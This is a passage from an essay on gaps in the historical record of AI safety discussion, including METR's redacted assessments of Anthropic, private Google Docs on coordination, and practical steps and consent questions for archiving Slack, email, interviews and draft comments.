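Other material still exists but outsiders can't read it, such as companies' Slack archives, MIRI's undisclosed research, and documents that lawyers exchanged but never filed in open court. This loss is reversible while someone keeps the files. Historians used to benefit from what archivists call "preservation through neglect", in which papers lay forgotten for fifty years and then reached a library. Rosenzweig argued that this doesn't work for digital files. The heirs of a 1980s writer may find floppy disks that no current computer can read. A company that keeps its messages private for 25 years may find that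 it can't open them, or that an automatic setting deleted them.

Other material is open to anyone, but few people will find it, such as arguments on public Discord servers or comments below forgotten posts. Historians mostly need time and better tools to recover it. Part of the difficulty is the quantity of text, which Milligan (2016) argued in *The Problem of History in the Age of Abundance* will decisively change how historians do research. Historians can't read everything, so they will search for particular words, and a search for "alignment" could miss an early discussion whose participants called the subject "Friendly AI".

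Finally, some of the discussion was spoken and never written down, even in some formal safety reviews. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, checked Anthropic's report on the risk that its models might commit sabotage. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) drew partly on non-public evidence that Anthropic had given verbally. Such conversations fall outside the archival gap as defined here and survive only in people's memories. Interviews can recover some of what was said, but a person asked in 2026 about a conversation in 2016 may describe what they believe now.

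### METR's redacted assessment

METR's more recent work at Anthropic shows that closed material can matter a great deal. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. The evaluators thought AI's contribution to the research probably explained most of the acceleration.

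Anthropic had given METR an unusual amount of access. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a passage in which METR lists data on several stages of training, test scores for internal models, forecasts for a future model and interviews with staff. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, AI systems building better AI systems.) But Anthropic could remove non-public information from the published version, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. It said this information was confidential and could accelerate other AI developers.

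METR had kept the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether any findings depended significantly on them. It published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. A future historian will therefore know that the evidence existed, roughly what most of it concerned, and who had seen it. That is much better than an unmarked omission, although METR warned that some redactions were hard to describe clearly without revealing the redacted information.

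The amount of redacted text is a poor guide to how much is missing. When METR evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5 in 2025, it redacted some details, including longer extracts from the model's reasoning, but Lucas Sato of METR explained on LessWrong that none of this had affected its conclusions. A document with no redactions may still depend on unpublished evidence. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, Anthropic's February 2026 report contained no specific redactions for METR to comment on. Yet it relied substantially on internal tests, internal monitoring and a survey of how staff used the models, and it only summarized the results.

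Public evidence alone could also have misled someone about the pace of progress. Mowshowitz points out that someone looking only at publicly available models could argue that progress jumped once, with Anthropic's Mythos model, and otherwise continued at its old rate. That argument fails once the data include internal models.

Mowshowitz adds that people inside the companies had already been saying loudly and publicly that what they knew pointed to fast progress. Historians can use such statements as indirect evidence about closed documents. Insiders may have reasons to exaggerate, so historians should treat these statements with caution, but it would be odd to ignore them.

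Releasing the redacted evidence might not settle the matter either. METR wrote that much of it had several plausible interpretations and that researchers at both organisations were still very uncertain.

Liam Byrne, who chairs the British House of Commons committee on business and science, asked Anthropic for the full report on 27 November. Pip White, Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, refused on 4 December in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic* (2026). White accepted that the redactions made METR's work hard for others to verify, and called this a trade-off that the company was still assessing. Byrne (2026) replied that day, in a letter with the same title, that a good reason not to publish the report didn't justify withholding it from a committee that would treat it as confidential. He gave Anthropic until 11 December to provide a copy on that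 basis. If Anthropic does so, a third institution will have the report, but the public still won't be able to read the evidence.

### The coordination documents of 2019

A question Dai asked on LessWrong in 2019 is the clearest example of how the gap can mislead. Many technical researchers had stopped aiming for a complete solution to AI safety and hoped instead for partial solutions that would buy time, or that would work only if the world cooperated on AI much more than it did. Dai asked who was working out how to achieve that cooperation, and where they were discussing it. The only group Dai could name was the Center for the Governance of AI at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute.

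The people who replied named more organisations, but no busy public forum. One person mentioned a prize, held the year before, for papers on the subject, and said that its entrants had talked a little in person but the papers had mostly gone "into a void where no one builds on each others work".

Someone then told Dai that a fair amount of discussion was happening in private. Some of it would eventually appear in a book or paper, and people were keeping some of it back because they thought the ideas might be dangerous to spread. Dai later got access to a small sample of the Google Docs, which Dai thought was at least somewhat representative.

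Their contents worried Dai. The governance researchers all seemed to assume that a reasonable investment in safety research would produce advanced AI that was both safe and able to compete with less careful rivals. They saw coordination mainly as a way to stop developers from neglecting safety to get ahead. But technical researchers were discussing the possibility that no feasible investment would be enough. If so, the world would at some point have to coordinate to limit, slow or stop the development of AI, which is much harder to arrange.

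A historian who had only the public posts would probably have concluded, wrongly, that coordination was neglected, because few posts discussed it and outsiders couldn't open the documents where people were writing about it. The historian might also have mistaken the technical researchers' doubts for the view of the whole field, since they were the ones arguing on the forums, and then been puzzled by governance proposals designed for the easier problem. Published governance papers might have offered a clue, but people seldom spell out an assumption they think all their readers share.

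Dai's account isn't conclusive. One commenter said it matched their impression of governance researchers who weren't closely involved in technical work, except for Nick Bostrom. Another was happy for many governance researchers to work on less extreme measures to build credibility. If some of the people who wrote the private documents were doing this, they may have doubted the assumption themselves. A historian who obtained the documents would still need to ask whom they were meant to persuade.

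Dai knew at least one person who had left an AI safety organisation partly because they had become convinced that its goal was too difficult. Another person had privately told Dai that they had little idea how their research would eventually help, and as far as Dai knew, had never written anything like that publicly. A participant in the thread had very different impressions but didn't pursue the disagreement publicly, because resolving it would have meant discussing particular people.

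These researchers are especially easy to misread, because the public record might show only that one changed jobs and the other kept publishing papers. Dai suggested a private forum where people could discuss such doubts frankly. That might well have helped the researchers, but it would have left historians with access to less of the discussion.

### Silence and forum regulars

Both mistakes in the coordination case come from a selection effect, because the surviving documents are not a fair sample of those that existed. People post about some subjects more readily than others, and some people hardly post at all.

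An accurate search result can still mislead. In a comment on *Trying for five minutes on AI strategy*, a reader looking for posts on how the politics of AI risk might develop had apparently found only one on LessWrong and the EA Forum combined. That is good evidence that the two forums had neglected the subject, but weak evidence that nobody in AI safety was worrying about it. The commenter was worried, and thought AI safety would almost inevitably become politically polarised.

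Participants may disagree about whether a subject was difficult to raise. In a later argument on LessWrong, the AI researcher Andrew Critch complained that it had felt fraught even to suggest coordinating on AI risk with people outside the site's community. Another user replied that people had suggested coordination all the time. A historian who counts the public suggestions will miss any posts that people decided not to write.

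Interviews help with this if the historian asks people why they didn't post as well as what they thought. Job advertisements, grants and conference programmes can help too. If an organisation hired three people to work on a subject, it presumably cared about it, even if none of them mentioned it on a forum.

A historian can avoid mistaking forum regulars for the whole field by collecting names from staff pages, conference programmes and the author lists of papers, then checking which of those people never appear on LessWrong or the Alignment Forum. If the missing people are mostly policy researchers, for example, or employees of one company, the historian can't safely treat the posts as evidence of their views. This method will still miss volunteers and anyone whose employer didn't list them.

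### Dates and credit

The date of the first public post shows only that an idea existed by then. Dai's revision of updateless decision theory, for example, was about two years old when it first appeared in public.

Something similar happened over a period of months with Anthropic's estimates of how much AI had sped up its own work. In the public version of its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic wrote that the speedup was considerable, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that a private version, which METR also read, was less definite. Its central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but added that a factor above two seemed plausible. METR calculated that one of the company's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

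The public sentence was consistent with the central estimate, but it left out how close the estimate was to two and how uncertain Anthropic was. Anthropic thought a doubling was plausible by August, but a historian with only the public version might conclude that nobody took one seriously until METR's assessment in November. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the evaluators agreed that the company's models of mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought those models might already have crossed its early warning threshold.

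Citations of unpublished drafts help check dates. If a 2018 paper cites an unpublished draft from 2017, the draft must have existed by the time the paper came out. Dated emails and version histories are better evidence. Interviews are less reliable for dating, since even written accounts disagree about when the Extropians list stopped being private.

Public posts can also mislead historians about who had an idea. If Vladimir Slepnev hadn't credited Gary Drescher with the "agent simulates predictor" problem, readers would have credited Slepnev. People who comment on drafts are more likely to go uncredited, since an author can accept an objection, rewrite the paragraph and publish it without any sign of where the improvement came from.

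Acknowledgements give the historian a list of people to ask, but they are a poor guide to how much each person contributed. The Alignment Research Center's special thanks to Holden Karnofsky, for example, could mean that he supplied a central idea or that he read several drafts. Some of the people thanked may have disagreed with the whole text. A historian would do best to interview the author and the commenter separately and compare their answers with the draft, if either still has it.

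Even the name on a message may be wrong. Rosenzweig noted that the public archive of Usenet, an early network of discussion groups, contained hundreds of messages whose writers had deliberately used someone else's name.

Once historians know about the gap, they may make the opposite mistake and credit private circles with too much. Someone may claim to have written down an idea years earlier in a document nobody else can see. The claim may be true, but people misremember, and an old remark can seem closer to the finished theory after someone else has worked it out. Without the emails from the private decision theory list, for example, historians can't settle the dispute over how important the list was.

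### Did earlier science leave a better record?

Scientists have long discussed their work privately, and AI safety researchers are not unusual in doing so. In letters of the 1640s, Robert Boyle referred to an "invisible college", a circle of people who exchanged ideas about natural philosophy. The historian of science Derek de Solla Price revived the phrase in the 1960s for leading researchers in a specialty who sent one another unpublished papers and met at conferences. People outside the group had to wait for the journals. The private Google Docs that Dai described in 2019 fit this pattern well.

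Dating ideas by publication is also risky in older fields. Leibniz published the calculus first, in 1684, but Newton had worked out his own version in the 1660s. Historians can be confident of this because Newton's manuscripts survive.

Rosenzweig thought that most of the record of earlier periods had disappeared, and rejected the idea of a golden age of preservation. Historians of AI safety have hundreds of thousands of public messages, many dated to the minute, far more than survives from most earlier communities of comparable size.

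Rosenzweig describes a system in which research libraries keep published works and national archives keep government records. The papers of businesses, voluntary groups and individuals reach archives much less reliably, and enthusiasts save much of the rest. Most private discussion of AI safety belongs to businesses, voluntary groups and individuals, so no institution has a clear duty to collect it.

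Digital records also tend to fail more completely than paper, which usually decays slowly and unevenly. A letter with a torn corner or faded ink may still be mostly legible, but Rosenzweig warned that a single damaged bit can make an entire digital document unreadable. Digital records are also quick to delete in bulk. Someone destroying Newton's papers would have had to gather and burn them, while a Slack owner can delete years of messages by changing a setting.

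Rosenzweig asked whether historians of the digital age would face scarcity or abundance. Historians of AI safety probably face both. There are far more public posts than one person can read, and very few records of how companies made particular safety decisions. This combination may be more misleading than scarcity alone. A historian with only a dozen letters knows that most of the correspondence is missing, but could easily mistake thousands of forum posts for most of what people wrote.

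Sociologists found a partial solution decades ago. For *Invisible Colleges* (1972), Diana Crane sent questionnaires to researchers in two specialties, one in mathematics and one in rural sociology, and used their answers to work out who had communicated with and influenced whom. The same approach could work for AI safety because most people who have taken part since 2015 are still alive. It would show which private conversations a historian should ask about, but not what people said in them.

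## What can still be saved, and with whose consent?

Much can still be saved, mostly by the people who took part in the discussions. The owner of a chat workspace can export it, a researcher can give an email account to a library that keeps it closed for decades, and participants can describe old arguments to an interviewer. Authors can publish the comments on their drafts. Getting consent is usually harder than the technical work, because almost every private message involves at least two people.

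### Exporting a workspace

An export is the cheapest of these options and the most urgent. The owner of a free Slack workspace can save the past year of messages from its public channels at no charge, but loses the oldest day's messages with each day of delay. According to Slack, the download also includes a list of channels and a log of what connected apps did. The JSON files are awkward to read, so a group may want to convert them into ordinary pages, but it should keep the originals in case the conversion drops something.

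The University of Michigan's help page *Slack* advises people who own free workspaces outside the university's system to export the public channels and copy other important material into text documents. Copying by hand is slow, and the person doing it decides what matters. But anyone in a private channel can do it without applying to Slack, so it is a sensible way to save one long argument.

The main risk is that an owner can export the public channels without asking anyone. The members wrote for a few dozen colleagues, and an export puts their words in a file that someone could lose or pass on. Exports can also contain more than people expect, as users of the Community Archive found when it published posts they had meant for small groups.

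### Giving email to a library

Libraries have long accepted private letters on condition that nobody reads them for some years, and they have adapted the practice to email. *The Future of Email Archives* (2018), published by the Council on Library and Information Resources, describes how this works. The Andrew W. Mellon Foundation and the Digital Preservation Coalition set up the task force of archivists and technologists that wrote it.

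The library and the donor begin by signing a legally binding agreement, often a deed of gift. The agreement should record any limits on access and what the library must do with material it doesn't keep. CLIR recommends contacting donors early in their careers, while they still use their accounts. Many people don't think of email as part of their papers, and an archivist who arrives after a donor's death may not have the passwords. This advice suits AI safety because people in the field often change employers and may lose an account each time.

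Next, someone has to look for sensitive material. Software can find phone numbers fairly easily, but has more trouble with a secret that is apparent only when several messages are read together. The same words may also be harmless in one message and private in another. As Wickner et al. (2017) point out, people may write to their family, boss and doctor from a single account.

Stanford's free program ePADD helps with this. Schneider, Chan and colleagues (2017), in *ePADD*, describe its four parts:

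- **Appraisal** lets donors search their email before handing it over, and withhold or restrict messages. For example, a donor can search for the names of diseases but leave out mailing lists, so that newsletters don't bury a friend's diagnosis.
- **Processing** lets an archivist repeat the search and prepare the collection for readers.
- **Discovery** puts information about the collection online, such as the names of correspondents, without the text of the messages.
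- **Delivery** shows the full text of unrestricted messages on a computer in the library's reading room.

A historian could therefore learn from home that two researchers had corresponded, then travel to the library to read what they wrote. But the online list could harm people who would want to hide that they were in touch at all.

ePADD is still in use. Stanford, Harvard and the University of Manchester worked together in 2021 and 2022 to add support for more email formats and a way to preserve the messages' original order, according to the University of Illinois. Harvard then retired its own email-archiving system and adopted ePADD in early 2023 (Harvard's *ePADD*). COPTR, a directory of preservation tools, lists a new version from September 2025.

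The last protection is a closure period. In 2018, according to CLIR, the Smithsonian kept its senior staff's email closed for 15 years after acquiring it, and Princeton kept its administrators' email closed for 40. Harvard closed its administrative records for 50 years from their creation and records about individual students and employees for at least 80. These rules cover the institutions' own records, but professors who gave Harvard their papers negotiated their own terms, and an AI safety researcher presumably could too.

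A long closure makes donors more willing, but it also makes the records harder to understand. Under an 80-year rule, an email from 2018 would open in 2098, when anyone who could explain its jokes and abbreviations would probably be dead.

Reviewing the messages takes a lot of time. The US National Archives needed more than 6,000 hours of work to release 75,000 pages of Supreme Court Justice Elena Kagan's email, or nearly five minutes a page. An average university email archive holds about 40,000 messages, according to CLIR. Reviewing that many at five minutes each would take over 3,000 hours.

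Some libraries avoid most of this work by keeping the whole account closed and checking only the messages a researcher asks to see. CLIR cites an estimate that software could have cut the review of 47,650 documents in a legal case from 686 hours to 98. Today's language models could presumably do better, though some donors might not want an AI company's system reading their messages.

Libraries that archive a donor's email don't get consent from the other people in the correspondence. Stanford's collection of the poet Robert Creeley's email has about 50,000 messages and 24,000 correspondents, far too many to ask. Libraries rely instead on the donor's agreement, screening and delay, and CLIR concedes that the problem of third parties can seem intractable. Putting the full text online is harder because the library also needs copyright permission.

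A library may also turn a collection down. But the American Library Association's archives accepted the email list of one group, the Progressive Librarians Guild. A library might take a closed list such as decision-theory-workshop on similar terms if the list's members agreed.

Employees usually can't donate their work email, which probably contains much of the most interesting material about AI safety. According to CLIR, companies often see old email as a legal liability and prefer to delete it. A company could instead follow the US National Archives' advice to federal agencies, which is to keep the whole accounts of senior officials rather than judge messages one by one. This would preserve what a head of safety sent and received, but would miss many arguments between junior colleagues.

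### Recording interviews

No oral history project or archive devoted to AI safety appears to exist. The nearest equivalent may be *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024), which draws on 17 interviews with experts in the field. Its author wanted to collect opinions that existed only in people's heads and in lunchtime conversations at AI labs and shared offices, according to the introduction.

That is close to what a historian needs, but the interviews covered what people believed at the time, not earlier events. Everyone interviewed took existential risk from AI at least somewhat seriously. The author also presented the result as a personal interpretation, and usually wrote it up one to four months after the interview. An earlier project interviewed 97 AI researchers in early 2022 about the risks of advanced AI and published 83 of the transcripts. The transcripts are useful evidence of AI researchers'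 opinions, but they aren't a history of the safety field either.

Other projects cover the history of AI more generally. Interviewers for the University of Edinburgh's *Oral Histories* spoke to Geoffrey Hinton and others in 2024 about AI and computer science at the university. Carnegie Mellon University has video and transcripts from 22 AI scholars, though one of the collection's creators said "It's not a history project", because the scholars were talking about the future.

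Edinburgh's procedure would work for interviews about AI safety. Each person received an information sheet and signed a consent form before the interview, then corrected the transcript before the university published it. This prevents misquotation, but it also lets people soften remarks they regret. A project could ask permission to keep the recording and open it after some years, so that historians could compare it with the published transcript.

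Interviews don't take long to record. An interviewer for the American Institute of Physics spent two hours on Zoom with each of three physicists, according to AIP's *Preservation Week*. Thirty interviews of that length would produce 60 hours of recordings, which someone would have to transcribe and check.

The three physicists were chosen because they were early in their careers and the institute's collection covers mostly older ones. An AI safety project could easily develop the same bias by interviewing only the founders of organisations. Junior researchers saw different things, and some will leave the field and become hard to find. Interviewing them now and repeating the interviews in ten years would also show how their memories had changed.

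Of these options, only interviews can recover a conversation nobody wrote down. They also make consent simpler, because people can describe their own part without handing over anyone else's messages. But interviewees will still talk about people who aren't present, and employees may have signed agreements that limit what they can say.

### Publishing a draft's comments

LessWrong has come close to making private comments easy to publish. In July 2018 the site began letting authors share drafts with particular users, who could comment on them (*LW Update 2018-07-27* (2018)). The team later removed draft comments, partly because it was unclear whether they should stay attached once the post was public, according to a team member in *What do drafts look like*.

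In 2019, Raymond Arnold wanted a one-click way to publish comments on LessWrong drafts. When LessWrong later added editing features like those of Google Docs, the developers said they would look into it. The editor LessWrong announced in 2026 lets people and AI systems comment on and suggest edits to a shared draft. The announcement describes no way to publish those comments with the post, so the site doesn't seem to have the feature yet.

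Authors who want to keep the comments on a draft should save a copy before changing its sharing settings. In an older version of LessWrong's editor, comments could disappear if an author turned off link sharing and hadn't shared the draft with anyone by name. LessWrong warned that these comments might be recoverable only for "an unknown period of time".

Until there is a button for publishing the comments on a draft, an author can do it by hand. If eight people left 45 comments and half were about typos, the author would need to write eight short messages asking permission to publish the rest. The objections and the author's replies, which readers of a finished post usually don't see, could go in an appendix. This might take an evening.

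Authors should probably ask for consent after the discussion, with no as the default, so that people don't start polishing their comments for the public. But an author who already plans to ask should say so at the start, so that nobody feels tricked.

LessWrong also has a dialogue feature for people who are willing from the start to publish. According to *Announcing Dialogues*, two users write to each other and can publish the exchange after three or four substantial replies. This preserves the order of the argument, but the participants know they may have an audience.

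### The case against saving everything

Many people wrote privately because someone had promised them confidentiality. Subscribers to Yudkowsky's 1999 list, for example, agreed not even to discuss unmarked posts with friends. That agreement still holds, even if the posts would interest a historian and much time has passed, since nobody said it would lapse after thirty years. Only the people who wrote the messages can release one another from it.

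Delaying public access to private records can ease worries about privacy, because a colleague's illness or a rejected job application is usually much less sensitive after everyone concerned has died. If the records open sooner, a library can remove such details first, though it may miss some. Delay does less for someone who fears looking foolish to later generations, and that person should be able to refuse consent.

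Dangerous research is harder to archive safely, because it may not look dangerous at the time. If a library publishes a passage and later learns that it could help someone build a harmful system, it can't recall the copies people have made. Even a closed archive adds another place from which someone could steal the material. Archives should therefore redact the technical details and keep the rest. They should mark each removal, as METR did with its Anthropic assessment, unless the mark itself would reveal too much.

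The most serious objection to archiving old conversations is that it may change new ones. CLIR found that people often respond to the idea of archiving their email by deleting too much, demanding that it stay closed for a long time or refusing to hand it over. AI company employees have another reason for caution, because a library's agreement to keep records closed may not stop a court from ordering their disclosure. If a team responds by switching to self-deleting messages or talking on walks, historians will lose the record of its later conversations. Nobody has measured how often this happens in AI safety.

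How much publishing private messages discourages people from writing things down probably depends on who decides to publish. Someone who discovers that a former colleague has published their messages has a good reason to stop, and much more reason than someone who was asked politely and could refuse. Asking each participant is therefore worth the trouble even for a historian who cares only about the size of the record.

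People who regret what they wrote will refuse consent most often, so the surviving record may make a group look wiser and friendlier than it was. Marking the gaps helps readers notice this, but they still won't know what is missing. Even so, a record with marked gaps is better than a complete one obtained by breaking promises, because people who heard about the broken promises would be less candid in the next group.

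### Closing a 40-member Slack group

Suppose an AI safety reading group has 40 members on a free Slack workspace and plans to close the workspace at the end of January 2027. The public channels have 6,000 messages from the past year, and older messages are already gone. Five organisers also share a private channel.

The owner should announce the plan and export the messages the same day, because waiting two weeks for everyone's answer would lose about 230 of the oldest ones. The owner should keep the file encrypted and promise to delete, by a fixed date, any message whose writer has not released it. Some members may dislike even this temporary copy, but any colleague in the channel could already have copied their messages, so the extra risk is small.

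Each member then decides whether an archive may keep their messages, and whether readers may eventually see them under the writer's name, under a pseudonym or not at all. Suppose 30 members agree to use their names, four want pseudonyms, two refuse and four don't reply. Silence shouldn't count as consent, so the archive leaves out the messages of the six who refused or didn't reply.

If all 40 members wrote equally often, removing messages from the six who did not agree would leave 5,100 of the 6,000 messages, or 85%. But a thread among five randomly chosen members would have only about a 42% chance of being complete, because all five must be among the 34 who agreed. The archive can put a dated marker where each removed message was, but someone also has to check that the replies don't quote it.

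On the free plan, Slack considers applications to export private conversations only if the export covers the whole workspace, including all 40 members' direct messages. That would be far too intrusive just to save the private channel, so the organisers should copy the channel by hand if all five agree. If one refuses, the other four can write an account of their own decisions or record interviews.

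The group has to download shared files separately while the workspace is still open, because the export has only links to them. It needs the owners' permission to save any linked Google Docs. These documents may matter more than the chat, since a message such as "comments here" is useless without the document.

Readers then screen the messages, which takes about 43 hours for 5,100 messages at 30 seconds each. They remove contact details, health information, gossip about people outside the group and anything about rejected applicants. A member with the right technical knowledge checks passages about unpublished research. ePADD was designed for email, so the group would have to rely on ordinary text searches and careful reading.

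The group could agree on a timetable like this:

| Material | Who must agree | When it opens |
|---|---|---|
| A short history of the group, with its reading lists | The organisers and anyone it names | When the group closes |
| Public-channel messages, after screening | The writer of each message | January 2037 |
| The organisers' channel, after screening | All five organisers | January 2047 |
| Research that might be dangerous | The writer and a technical reviewer | No fixed date; review in 2037 |
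| Direct messages | Both people | Not collected |

The organisers should find a library before promising anyone that one will hold the archive. If none will take it, two or three members can keep encrypted copies with written instructions about when to open them. They should store the password separately and tell more than one person where it is.

Before the owner deletes the workspace, someone else should open the export on another computer and check that it includes messages from the first and last weeks.
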